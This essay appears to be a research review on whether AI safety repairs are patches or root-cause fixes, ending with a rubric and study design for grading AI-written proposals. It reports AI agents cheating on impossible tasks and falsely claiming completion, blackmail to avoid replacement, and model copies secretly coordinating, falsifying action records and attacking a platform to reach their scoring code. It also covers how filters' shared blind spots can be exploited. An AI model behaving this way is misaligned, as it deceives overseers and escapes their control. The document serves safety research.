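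In experiments on older Claude models, Kutasov and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) found that training on cases like those in a test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Training that taught the reasons for good behaviour carried over further. The first result is what we would expect from a patch. The second is harder to classify as either a patch or a root-cause fix, because lessons in ethical reasoning don't repair any particular false assumption. The study therefore compares narrow training with broad training more directly than it compares patches with root-cause fixes. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was more pessimistic about alignment training in general, saying in December 2026 that it "often generalizes poorly".

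*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) takes a more favourable view of simple repairs. Early in 2025, models trained heavily with reinforcement learning were cheating on tests, lying and, in some evaluations, blackmailing people to avoid being replaced. Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo about it at Anthropic. The company then made example answers, training tasks and synthetic comparisons for preference training. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the rate of harmful behaviour by agents in Anthropic's tests fell to essentially zero. Scores in automated audits also improved substantially between May and November 2025.

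These results count against the strongest version of the nearest-unblocked argument. If every repair moved the problem to a neighbouring behaviour, audits that generate varied scenarios should have found those behaviours. But Leike calls the audits "very imperfect", and they miss harmful behaviour that the judge doesn't flag. Leike also says the models were still "on easy mode", because people could read and understand what they produced. If nobody could follow a model's actions, improving its safety score would be like hill-climbing on a test that researchers can't inspect or fully trust.

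### Errors that pass review

Science usually recovers from bad judgement. Physicists, for example, gave up the ether once they had contrary evidence from experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such correction works well when hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields such as psychology, where testing is harder. It may work even less well in alignment, because researchers who wrongly conclude that a powerful model is safe may not discover their mistake until the model does harm after deployment.

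Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to spot than human ones, for several reasons. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent might, for example, put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model. Agents can produce more work than anyone has time to check, and their arguments may eventually become too hard for people to follow.

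Current agents sometimes misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and in 29% of attempts GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. People can catch most such behaviour today. A patch that an agent mistakes for a root-cause fix would be harder to catch, because it raises the score and comes with a plausible explanation.

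The errors may also be shared, because copies of one model have the same weights and training data and so are likely to misjudge the same things. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). All ten might rest on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and that a safe model would always pass each paper's test while a scheming one would pass half the time. Ten independent passes would lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case even a scheming model would pass every test, the same ten passes would lower it only to about 9%.

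Some of these connections would be easy to find, such as two papers using the same measuring technique. Others might appear suddenly. For example, if a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once. Researchers could avoid combining so many results by having an agent pick the few that matter most, but then they would depend on the agent's choice.

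Leike answers that people can avoid having to judge a superintelligence directly by building an AI about as good as themselves at alignment research, checking its work while they can still understand it, and letting it tackle the harder problem. They could also ask models to replicate important results many times. A commenter on Leike's post objected that science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, and that this protection disappears when one model or a few closely related models do all the research. Replication by copies of the same agent would catch accidents, such as a lucky training run, but probably not a shared misconception. Nobody in this exchange measured how strongly agents' errors are correlated, but the agents that Chen and colleagues scored on alignment benchmarks converged on the same techniques, which is a reason to expect their errors to overlap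 substantially.

### Aircraft and agents

Flying became safe without a general theory of crashes, and the economics blogger Nicholas Decker thinks AI will become safe in the same way. His *AI Alignment is the Default* responds to *AI 2040*, a proposal to pause AI development at a high level of ability and use the AI to research alignment before going further. Decker expects little from such a pause because he regards alignment research as "patching particular bugs in the system". When metal fatigue in an engine brings down an aeroplane, the authorities require engine inspections, which removes that source of crashes. Engineers also test in advance, build in redundancy and monitor for anything unusual. They don't study how to stop flying saucers from crashing, but Decker says they will use the same methods on flying saucers if somebody invents them.

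Aviation's record supports only part of this. An air-safety researcher writing in Gizmodo describes how investigators tried to reconstruct every accident and identify its root causes, and how manufacturers and airlines then acted on the findings. Many of the small repairs were therefore root-cause fixes for small families of failures. Even the engine inspections count as one if the root cause is the assumption that an engine that was sound when installed is still sound. The DC-10's cargo door shows what happened when a manufacturer settled for less than a root-cause fix. The history of flying is therefore a good argument for dealing with failures one at a time and learning from each, but a much weaker one for suppressing symptoms.

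Scott Alexander, replying on the blog Astral Codex Ten, disputes the comparison itself. He asks Decker to imagine falling into Hell, where slow and dim-witted demons put him to work and beat him for every mistake and every attempt to escape. After a while he stops trying to escape. The demons now plan to make a million copies of him and give them superhuman strength. They aren't worried about a revolt, because beating has solved every problem so far. Decker would obviously have stopped only because he was weak, but the demons' method gives them no way to distinguish that from a real change in what he wants. A cracked engine doesn't pose this problem, because it can't choose when to break.

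Alexander's evidence that AI systems resemble the slave more than the engine is an incident of July 2026, which METR investigated. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of separate copies of its models on a test of hacking ability. In June, some of the copies found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI noticed the unusual traffic and closed the channel but didn't work out what the copies had been doing. In July, the copies found a better channel, and about 1,200 of them used it to discuss their tasks. They realised that some of the tasks were impossible and looked for ways to cheat. At least 96 of them falsified records of their own actions. Several hundred joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the code that scored them.

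Closing the first channel was a patch that left a nearby strategy, the second channel, open. The agents in July needn't have known about the June channel, since the same impossible tasks and the same reward for a high score were enough to make a second one worth finding. At least the GPT-5.6 Sol agents had also been through ordinary alignment training. In January, Leike had judged an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, to be about as well aligned as Anthropic's best.

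Alexander concedes in a footnote that the incident is weaker evidence than it looks. Research suggests that bad habits learned from this kind of reward don't immediately spread to very different situations, and companies may simply stop giving models impossible tasks, which would be an easy root-cause fix for this incident. The agents also did little to hide from people, and seem hardly to have taken them into account. They were pursuing a score, whereas the slave in the story wants his freedom and still wants it after the day's work is over. Alexander concludes that AI lies at some unknown point between aircraft and people.

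### What several layers can do

The best argument for imperfect measures is redundancy, which Decker mentions. When filters fail independently, their miss rates multiply, so if each misses 10% of harmful outputs, two together miss 1% and three miss 0.1%, even if none of them addresses the cause of the outputs.

The calculation changes if the layers share a weakness. Suppose that 5% of harmful outputs fall into a blind spot common to all the filters, perhaps because developers trained every filter on ratings from the same people. The share that gets through n layers is

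s + (1 − s) × mⁿ

where s is the share of outputs in the blind spot and m is the rate at which each filter misses the rest. For each filter to miss 10% overall, as before, m has to be about 5.3%.

| Number of layers | Missed if the layers fail independently | Missed with a 5% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

Testing the filters separately would show no difference between the two columns, because each filter misses 10% in both. But with three layers, the shared weakness lets through fifty times as much. A fourth filter with the same blind spot would barely help, while one without it that also missed 10% would cut the total from 5% to about 0.5%. Layers help most when they rest on different assumptions, and finding out what they have in common is a search for a root cause.

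The 5% figure also applies only to outputs that arise by accident. If training rewards a model for getting past the filters, its harmful outputs will tend to fall in the blind spot. Once half of them do, at least half will get through, however many filters of the same kind the developers add. This connects the argument about layers to Yudkowsky's, since redundancy works well against faults that don't depend on where the defences are, and an optimiser's faults may depend on that.

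### Unknown causes

Researchers can't repair an assumption they haven't identified, and they are sometimes wrong about which part of training produces a model's behaviour. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, by members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from pretraining combined with fine-tuning on examples. The researchers had not expected this, and they warn against assuming that it holds for other models. A team that looked for the root of a safety problem in the later, reward-based stages would have been looking in the wrong place.

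Waiting for a diagnosis also leaves users exposed to the failure. When a failure can be measured well, as in the benchmark experiments, agents can take only hours to find a patch that reduces it. Developers can deploy that patch while they keep looking for the cause.

Some patches, however, make the root cause harder to find. When a penalty is applied to written reasoning, the model stops describing what it does, and researchers lose one of the few places where they could have seen why. A filter that logs everything it blocks preserves the evidence, so somebody can later study the blocked outputs for a pattern. Researchers could reasonably ask an agent that proposes a patch whether the patch would preserve or remove such evidence.

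Causes also aren't always hard to find. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic noticed that the model often recognised when it was being evaluated, which makes good test results difficult to trust. The company fixed a root cause instead of training the model not to mention this. According to Leike, it found and removed a dataset that was producing much of the awareness, and the resulting model was both less aware of evaluations and less misaligned.

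Better tools may make such diagnoses more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures make a trait more frequent during reward-based training, so that developers can act on the pressure responsible. If it works on large models, developers will less often be able to excuse a patch by saying that nobody knows the cause of the failure.

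### Facts and stakes

Most of this dispute is about facts. Researchers could run more comparisons like the accidental one at Google to find out whether a penalty reduces a behaviour or only hides it. They could also measure how often copies of a model make the same mistake, and whether defences fail on the same inputs. A reader of Decker's essay suggested that even the argument about future AI is largely about whether today's AI reliably does what people want, because both sides expect later AI to behave much like today's, only smarter.

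*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document written for colleagues at Anthropic, accepts that most current models are pretty well aligned, but its title suggests that the author thinks this proves little about later ones. The remaining factual question is whether dangerous failures will first appear in a mild form, in models that people can still understand and correct. Decker and Leike both rely to some extent on this being true, though Leike is much less sure that it will last, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that failures will appear this way.

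Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the risks. Suppose patching leaves a 1% chance of an unrecoverable failure with each new generation of models. Over twenty generations, the total risk is about 18%. One person might accept this because AI brings large benefits, or because a careful company that slows down may lose its lead to a careless one, as Decker fears. Another might refuse to accept it for almost any benefit. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports an estimate by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that political will and heavy investment could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. People who accept that estimate could still disagree about whether it is reassuring, depending on what they think is at stake.

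Decker disagrees with Alexander mostly about probability, not about whether humanity should gamble on its survival. He thinks AI is unlikely to destroy humanity unless people direct it to. Baum, by contrast, makes the stakes explicit, saying that people may need to win the race between agents and monitors every time.

How much harm a failed patch does also depends on the safety method. If a patch for sycophancy fails, some users get bad advice until the next update, and developers learn from their complaints. A failed patch to a monitor is more serious when the monitor watches agents with access to a company's training systems, because those agents may be able to change the next update.

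## How to grade the structure of an AI-written proposal

Before developers deploy an AI-written fix for a safety method, they need to know whether it is a patch. They can't learn this from a benchmark score, and the explanation that comes with the fix may be wrong. Somebody has to examine what cause the proposal gives for the failure and whether its parts address that cause. Searches up to early December 2026 found no rubric for doing this with alignment proposals, although several rubrics cover part of it.

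### Five questions for a grader

The difference between a patch and a root-cause fix suggests five questions. The table shows how two proposals about sycophancy might answer them.

| Question | Answer that points to a root-cause fix | Answer that points to a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Which assumption failed? | Raters approve of true answers more than agreeable ones | "The model is too agreeable" |
| What evidence shows it? | Raters chose the agreeable falsehood in 60% of comparisons with a known answer | Three transcripts of the model agreeing |
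| Which component answers it? | Raters no longer see the user's opinion | A filter for sudden changes of answer |
| What unseen failures should the fix prevent? | Praise for flawed business plans, acceptance of invalid proofs | More false dates |
| What could developers now remove? | The penalty on flattering phrases | Nothing |

"The model is too agreeable" only names the symptom. An assumption is a claim that could turn out to be false, so a grader should be able to say what observation would refute it. The evidence should also count against other explanations. For example, if the model agreed with false claims as often before preference training, the ratings used in that training can't be the main cause, even if they are biased.

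A proposal can also contain a good diagnosis and a remedy that doesn't fit it. *ARGUS* (2026) evaluates an AI system that diagnoses failures in large computing services, and describes a case in which the system got the diagnosis right but told the engineer to query the wrong software registry as part of the repair. Graders should therefore mark the diagnosis and the remedy separately. This also lets them credit an agent that names the cause and explains that it isn't allowed to change it.

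### Testing a diagnosis on new failures

The fourth question asks for a testable prediction. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests such predictions about the failures of AI agents on tasks such as editing code and analysing spreadsheets. When an agent fails a task, another model writes an explanation that names the mistake and its suspected trigger. The system then builds "sibling" tasks, which keep that trigger but change the subject, the data or the file format. If an agent computed a total but never saved the report, a sibling might ask for a database query whose result must also be saved to a file. The researchers treat the mistake as a recurring behaviour if it reappears in at least two thirds of the siblings, with a minimum of three.

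They tested 119 explanations, and 94 of them had enough siblings for a verdict. Only 20 met the standard, and 48 didn't predict any new failures. An explanation that fails this test may still be right about the original run, because agents make some mistakes only occasionally. But a grader who accepted every plausible diagnosis would have accepted many that predicted no new failures.

Building fair siblings is hard. In 565 of 1,451 attempts to build a task, an automated reviewer found a shortcut that would have earned a pass without the intended work. Siblings for a safety method would need the same scrutiny. They would also test only the diagnosis, so researchers would have to install the fix and run the siblings again to test it.

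### What existing rubrics reward

Rubrics for research proposals usually take the problem as the author states it. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a model score machine-learning proposals from 1 to 5 for "task-method consistency". The score depends on whether the method solves the stated problem, and any part unconnected to the hypothesis counts as a warning sign. This can expose unnecessary parts, but if the stated problem is that an assistant endorses false dates, a rule about dates solves it completely and deserves a 5.

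Wang and colleagues' main measure compares a proposal with papers published after it, on the theory that a good proposal predicts where research is going. If researchers spend the next year patching a method, a proposal for one more patch scores well. They acknowledge that the measure favours mainstream and incremental work.

Two other rubrics look at assumptions. *EvoScientist* (2026) includes a ten-point scale on which the top score requires a proposal to state and justify every assumption, and a proposal that rests on demonstrably incorrect ones gets 2. *CausalSmith* (2026), which describes a system for automated research on cause and effect, checks whether each assumption that a proposal calls standard is in fact standard. Its reviewer must also cite the exact page, section or equation when it objects that a result is already published. A grader could demand equally precise evidence for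 a diagnosis. However, both rubrics examine only the new proposal's assumptions, and a patch can make very modest assumptions of its own while leaving the old method's false one in place.

*ScholarEval* (Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025), the literature-based evaluator that Ho and colleagues tested on research plans, assesses a proposal piece by piece. It extracts each method, searches for papers that used similar methods, and summarises whether those worked. It then compares the proposal's contributions with earlier research. On 117 research ideas, the best version scored 2.77 out of 5 for covering the points that expert reviewers had raised, while the same model without the system scored 2.18.

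Judging each piece of a proposal separately favors patchworks. A grader would find support in the literature for each of five familiar additions with good records elsewhere, but might find none for a new way of collecting ratings. Moussa and colleagues warn that the system may misjudge methods that nobody has yet shown to work.

Developers can also use rubrics to train models. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a model extract a research goal and ten requirements from each of several thousand published papers. They then rewarded a second model for writing plans that met the requirements. Experts considered 84% of the requirements necessary for a good plan. But how deeply such a rubric addresses a problem depends on the paper it came from. The rubric may require a plan to identify the false assumption behind the problem if the paper did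 so, or to add a filter if the paper did that.

Ho and colleagues graded whether a plan's experiments could test its hypothesis. A plan to show that a filter blocks certain outputs can be sound in this sense even though the filter is a patch, so soundness doesn't distinguish a patch from a root-cause fix.

### A rubric that names the root cause

The closest existing instrument is a rubric template for grading AI-written fixes for bugs such as uninitialised variables, which Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google describe in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025). Three of the researchers first wrote their own rubrics and judged 52 fixes that had passed the tests. They often disagreed, partly because they had different ideas of the root cause. They then agreed on a template in which each rubric states the root cause, lists what a valid fix must do, and gives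 examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions. Three new raters who used rubrics written to this template agreed with one another much more often.

A common measure of such agreement is kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The table compares results from three studies that use slightly different versions of kappa, so small differences mean little.

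| Study | Who agreed with whom | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, code fixes | Three raters, each with their own rubric | 0.31 |
| | Three new raters with shared rubrics | 0.66 |
| | Model judge and human consensus | 0.57 |
| Fei and colleagues, failures in AI-run research | Judge that could open code and logs, and experts | 0.75 |
| | Judge that read only the transcript, and experts | 0.53 |
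| Goel and colleagues, research plans | Panel of three models and experts | 0.30 |

Shi and colleagues' model judge did better (0.75) on the easier fixes, those on which the human raters agreed unanimously. It rejected 219 of a larger set of 504 fixes that had passed their tests, listing failure to address the root cause as the reason for about a quarter of the rejections. The researchers found that some of the judge's reasons were wrong.

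A model drafted 50 rubrics from the bug reports and the developers' fixes, and people had to correct 44 of them. Nine contained factual errors, such as a wrong account of the root cause, and ten required a fix too much like the developer's. The judge's kappa was 0.38 with the uncorrected drafts. This approach also relied on a known correct fix, which a failing safety method doesn't have.

Fei and colleagues had no such fix to work from, because they were sorting the ways AI-run research goes wrong. Three experts labelled 50 research runs and revised the categories together, taking five rounds to reach a kappa of 0.85. Even then, they treated the group of categories covering shallow reasoning and failure to change course as less reliable. Judgements about the depth of a proposal probably belong in that group.

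Experts who simply compare proposals agree even less. Wang and colleagues asked three graduate students to choose between a model's proposal and one derived from a published paper, with ties allowed. All three gave the same answer for only 5% to 12% of pairs, depending on the question. Had they picked win, tie or loss at random, all three would have agreed 11% of the time. The proposals may have been about equally good, since the model's won 25 comparisons overall and lost 25.

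Kappa can also be low when graders agree on most answers. In *ARGUS*, two raters gave the same mark 83% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.36. They gave most answers the top mark, so they would have agreed about 74% of the time by chance. A measure designed for lopsided data was 0.81. If nearly all AI-written proposals were patches, graders would have the same problem, so a study should report raw agreement as well.

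### A constructed example with five parts

The following proposal and all its results are invented. An agent tries to make an assistant less sycophantic, and its proposal has five parts:

- A: an instruction to check dates and figures
- B: training examples, written by a model, in which the assistant corrects a user's mistake
- C: similar examples adapted from real conversations
- D: a penalty on flattering phrases
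- E: training examples in which the assistant keeps a correct answer after the user objects

Together, the parts close 40% of the safety gap, the difference between the assistant's original benchmark score and a perfect one. The researchers then run an ablation, removing each part in turn.

| Part | Gap closed without it | Points lost | Gap closed by this part alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39% | 1 | 1% |
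| B | 40% | 0 | 20% |
| C | 38% | 2 | 22% |
| D | 41% | −1 | −1% |
| E | 22% | 18 | 18% |

Removing one part at a time understates the value of B and C because they teach the same lesson. When the researchers remove one, the other still teaches it. The single removals therefore make E look responsible for most of the gain and the other parts look unnecessary. The losses from those removals add up to only 20 points, while the whole proposal closes 40% of the gap. If the researchers remove both B and C, the proposal closes only 18%, so the pair contributes 22 points, more than E.

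Ten further runs would test every pair. Researchers who want one number for each part can use its Shapley value, which is the average drop in score when that part is removed, taken over every order in which the parts could be removed. The values are 1 point for A, 10 for B, 12 for C, −1 for D and 18 for E, which add up to 40. Calculating them means scoring all 32 combinations of parts, or 16 hours of computing if each takes half an hour to train. The results for A and D may be noise. If the gap consists of 500 conversations that the original assistant got wrong, chance alone would move a score of 40% by about two points in either direction.

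Parts can also depend on one another, in which case removing them one at a time exaggerates the importance of each. This seems to have happened in Moussa and colleagues' ablation of ScholarEval. On research ideas about AI, ScholarEval scored 2.91 for covering the experts' points and the bare model scored 2.28, a gain of 0.63. Removing each of three components separately lowered the score by 0.44, 0.49 and 0.52, which add up to more than twice the gain. The comparison is rough because the bare model also lacks other parts of the system.

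Ablation shows which parts raise the score, but not whether they address the cause. To check, the researchers in the example test the assistant on flawed business plans and invalid proofs, where the same bias in the ratings should affect its answers. They also compare the proposal with a one-part alternative that hides users' opinions from the raters.

| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
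| Original benchmark | Proposal 40%, rival 33% | The proposal is better |
| Removing one part at a time | Only E seems to matter | One useful idea and four unnecessary ones |
| Removing B and C together | 18% remains | Two useful ideas |
| New failures | Proposal 8%, rival 30% | The proposal is mostly a patchwork |
| Adding the rival, then removing A to E | 45% falls to 33% | The rival makes most of the proposal unnecessary |

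Without the rival, removing all five parts costs 40 points. With it, removing them costs 12.

The rival's 30% matters as much as the proposal's 8%. If both had closed 8%, the new failures might have had a different cause, and we could infer little from the proposal's low score about how deep it was. But changing what raters see reduces failures on business plans and proofs, so the ratings probably contribute to those failures, and the proposal doesn't change the ratings.

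Developers might still choose to deploy the proposal, because it closes more of the total gap than the rival does if the kinds of failure on the original benchmark make up more than about 76% of failures in real use. That advantage wouldn't show that the proposal is a root-cause fix.

### Persuasive diagnoses

If developers select agents by their answers to the five questions, agents will get better at writing answers that graders score highly. Goel and colleagues saw something similar when they used rubrics to train a model to write plans. A frozen copy of the model graded the plans, and its scores kept rising throughout training. After about 120 steps, scores from a stronger model no longer rose as fast. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the researchers suspect inflated the weaker grader's scores, so they used the version from step 100.

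Even that version had learned to overcomplicate its plans. Experts preferred its plans to the original model's in 70% of comparisons and considered them sounder. But the trained model won only 36% of the time on avoiding unnecessary steps and needless complexity, despite a 750-word limit and a guideline calling for economical plans.

*PReMISE* (2026) lists repairs for rubrics that reward appearances. One tells the judge not to give credit for surface features such as length and formatting. Another caps the total when an essential requirement fails, so that good marks elsewhere can't compensate. Suppose a proposal gets 5 out of 5 on four of the grading questions and 1 on whether any component answers the diagnosis. Its average is 4.2, which looks excellent, but with a cap of 2 the grade would reflect that the fix doesn't address the diagnosis.

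Caps don't help if the diagnosis is false but well written. The best protection is to make the agent commit to predictions and then test them. The agent shouldn't choose all the test cases, since it could predict failures that its patch already covers. A grader can work out what else would go wrong if the stated assumption were false, and test some of those failures without telling the agent which.

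### Simple proposals that aren't deep

A grader who distrusts patchworks may start to reward short proposals. In the constructed example, an agent could delete A, B and D and still close 40% of the original gap. The two-part version would look much more elegant but leave the ratings as biased as before. Complexity grades like the one Chen and colleagues used would also improve, simply because the proposal had fewer parts.

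The opposite mistake is to penalise a root-cause fix, such as the claim-checking system described earlier, because it needs several parts. Asking what each part is for makes more sense than counting the parts.

### Graders with the same blind spots

A grader who shares the author's false assumption won't question it. This is most likely when the same model writes and grades the proposal, but it can also happen with experts who all learned the standard method.

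Greater agreement among AI graders doesn't show that a rubric has improved. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) took rubrics for summaries, health advice and chat, found the clauses on which five AI judges from three companies disagreed most, and had a model rewrite them. Rewriting these clauses made the judges agree more than rewriting arbitrary ones did, but it brought them no closer to human graders. On two of the three datasets, even the agreement among judges improved by less than the researchers had required in advance.

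A better way to check the graders is to slip in proposals whose diagnosis the researchers know to be false and count how many the graders accept. Researchers can also include proposals with correct diagnoses that contradict common practice, which would reveal graders who reject whatever is unfamiliar.

### The cost of expert time

Goel and colleagues allowed experts 45 minutes to compare two plans. Three experts compared each of the 100 pairs, which took 225 hours in total, and the researchers ran the study only once. Ho and colleagues could get expert judgements for less than a third of their research plans. Checking a diagnosis would probably take longer than either task, because the grader has to think of rival explanations.

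Models could do some of the screening. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the model judge was right in 94% of its rejections but only 65% of its approvals. By my calculation, it approved 63 of the 115 fixes, so experts who read only those would have saved nearly half their time and missed three valid fixes. The judge's accuracy depended on rubrics that people had corrected.

*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) also found high agreement between AI judges and 12 human participants on whether explanations of program failures covered causes and next steps. The AI judges passed explanations more often than the participants did, particularly on brevity. A model could therefore check that a proposal answers all five questions, while experts decide whether the answers are true.

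### A study that would answer the question directly

To find out whether AI proposes patches or root-cause fixes, researchers need safety methods whose faults they already know. They could build, say, 40 methods that work and then make one assumption false in each. In one, the raters would favour agreement, and in another, a monitor would learn from records in which every attack happened to use the same tool. The researchers would switch each flaw on and off to confirm that it causes a family of failures. The methods would have to be new, so that models couldn't remember the answer from a published paper.

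Some methods should contain two flaws that independently cause failures, and a few should have only an isolated fault that a small patch fully repairs. Without these controls, an agent could do well by blaming a deep assumption every time.

AI agents and human researchers would receive the same description, the same half of the failures, and the same time and computing budget. Both groups could run experiments and change any part of the method, including the flawed part. Chen and colleagues' study can't settle the matter because its human researchers couldn't test their ideas and its agents couldn't collect new ratings.

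Somebody else would then rewrite every proposal in a common format, so that style wouldn't reveal the author. The graders in the shadow evaluations knew that an AI had written the papers. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a better method, used in repairing software for autonomous heavy vehicles. Experts and two AI judges from different companies rated the same 60 suggested causes in the same order, using the same rubric, with identifying details hidden. A rating of 4 or more meant that a fix based on the suggestion would be made in the right place.

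In the new study, the graders would know which assumption was false and would code the diagnosis and the remedy separately.

| | The remedy changes the false assumption | The remedy leaves it in place |
|---|---|---|
| **The diagnosis names it** | Root-cause fix | Diagnosed patch |
| **The diagnosis misses it** | Lucky root-cause fix | Undiagnosed patch |

If most AI proposals were diagnosed patches, agents would need help acting on what they find. Better redesign skills would make little difference if most were undiagnosed patches. Comparing the AI proposals with the human ones would show whether either pattern is specific to AI.

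Finally, the researchers would install each fix and measure how many of the withheld failures it prevents. They would also check whether the flawed component still influences the result, as in the deletion tests for code. If graders called a fix deep but it prevented none of the withheld failures, that would count against both the fix and the rubric.

The study would be expensive but feasible. It would need about 97 proposals from each group to distinguish a 40% rate of root-cause fixes from a 60% rate by the usual statistical standards. Three graders spending 45 minutes each on every proposal would need roughly 440 hours in total. At Chen and colleagues' rate of $150 an hour, with eight hours per idea, the human proposals would cost about $116,000. Proposals for the same method aren't fully independent, so the actual totals would be somewhat higher.

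Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones because they are limited to flaws someone could think of. Researchers could add a few real failures whose causes developers have since established, such as an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 recognising evaluations because of a particular dataset. They would have to test models trained before the explanation became public, which would exclude the newest models in many cases.
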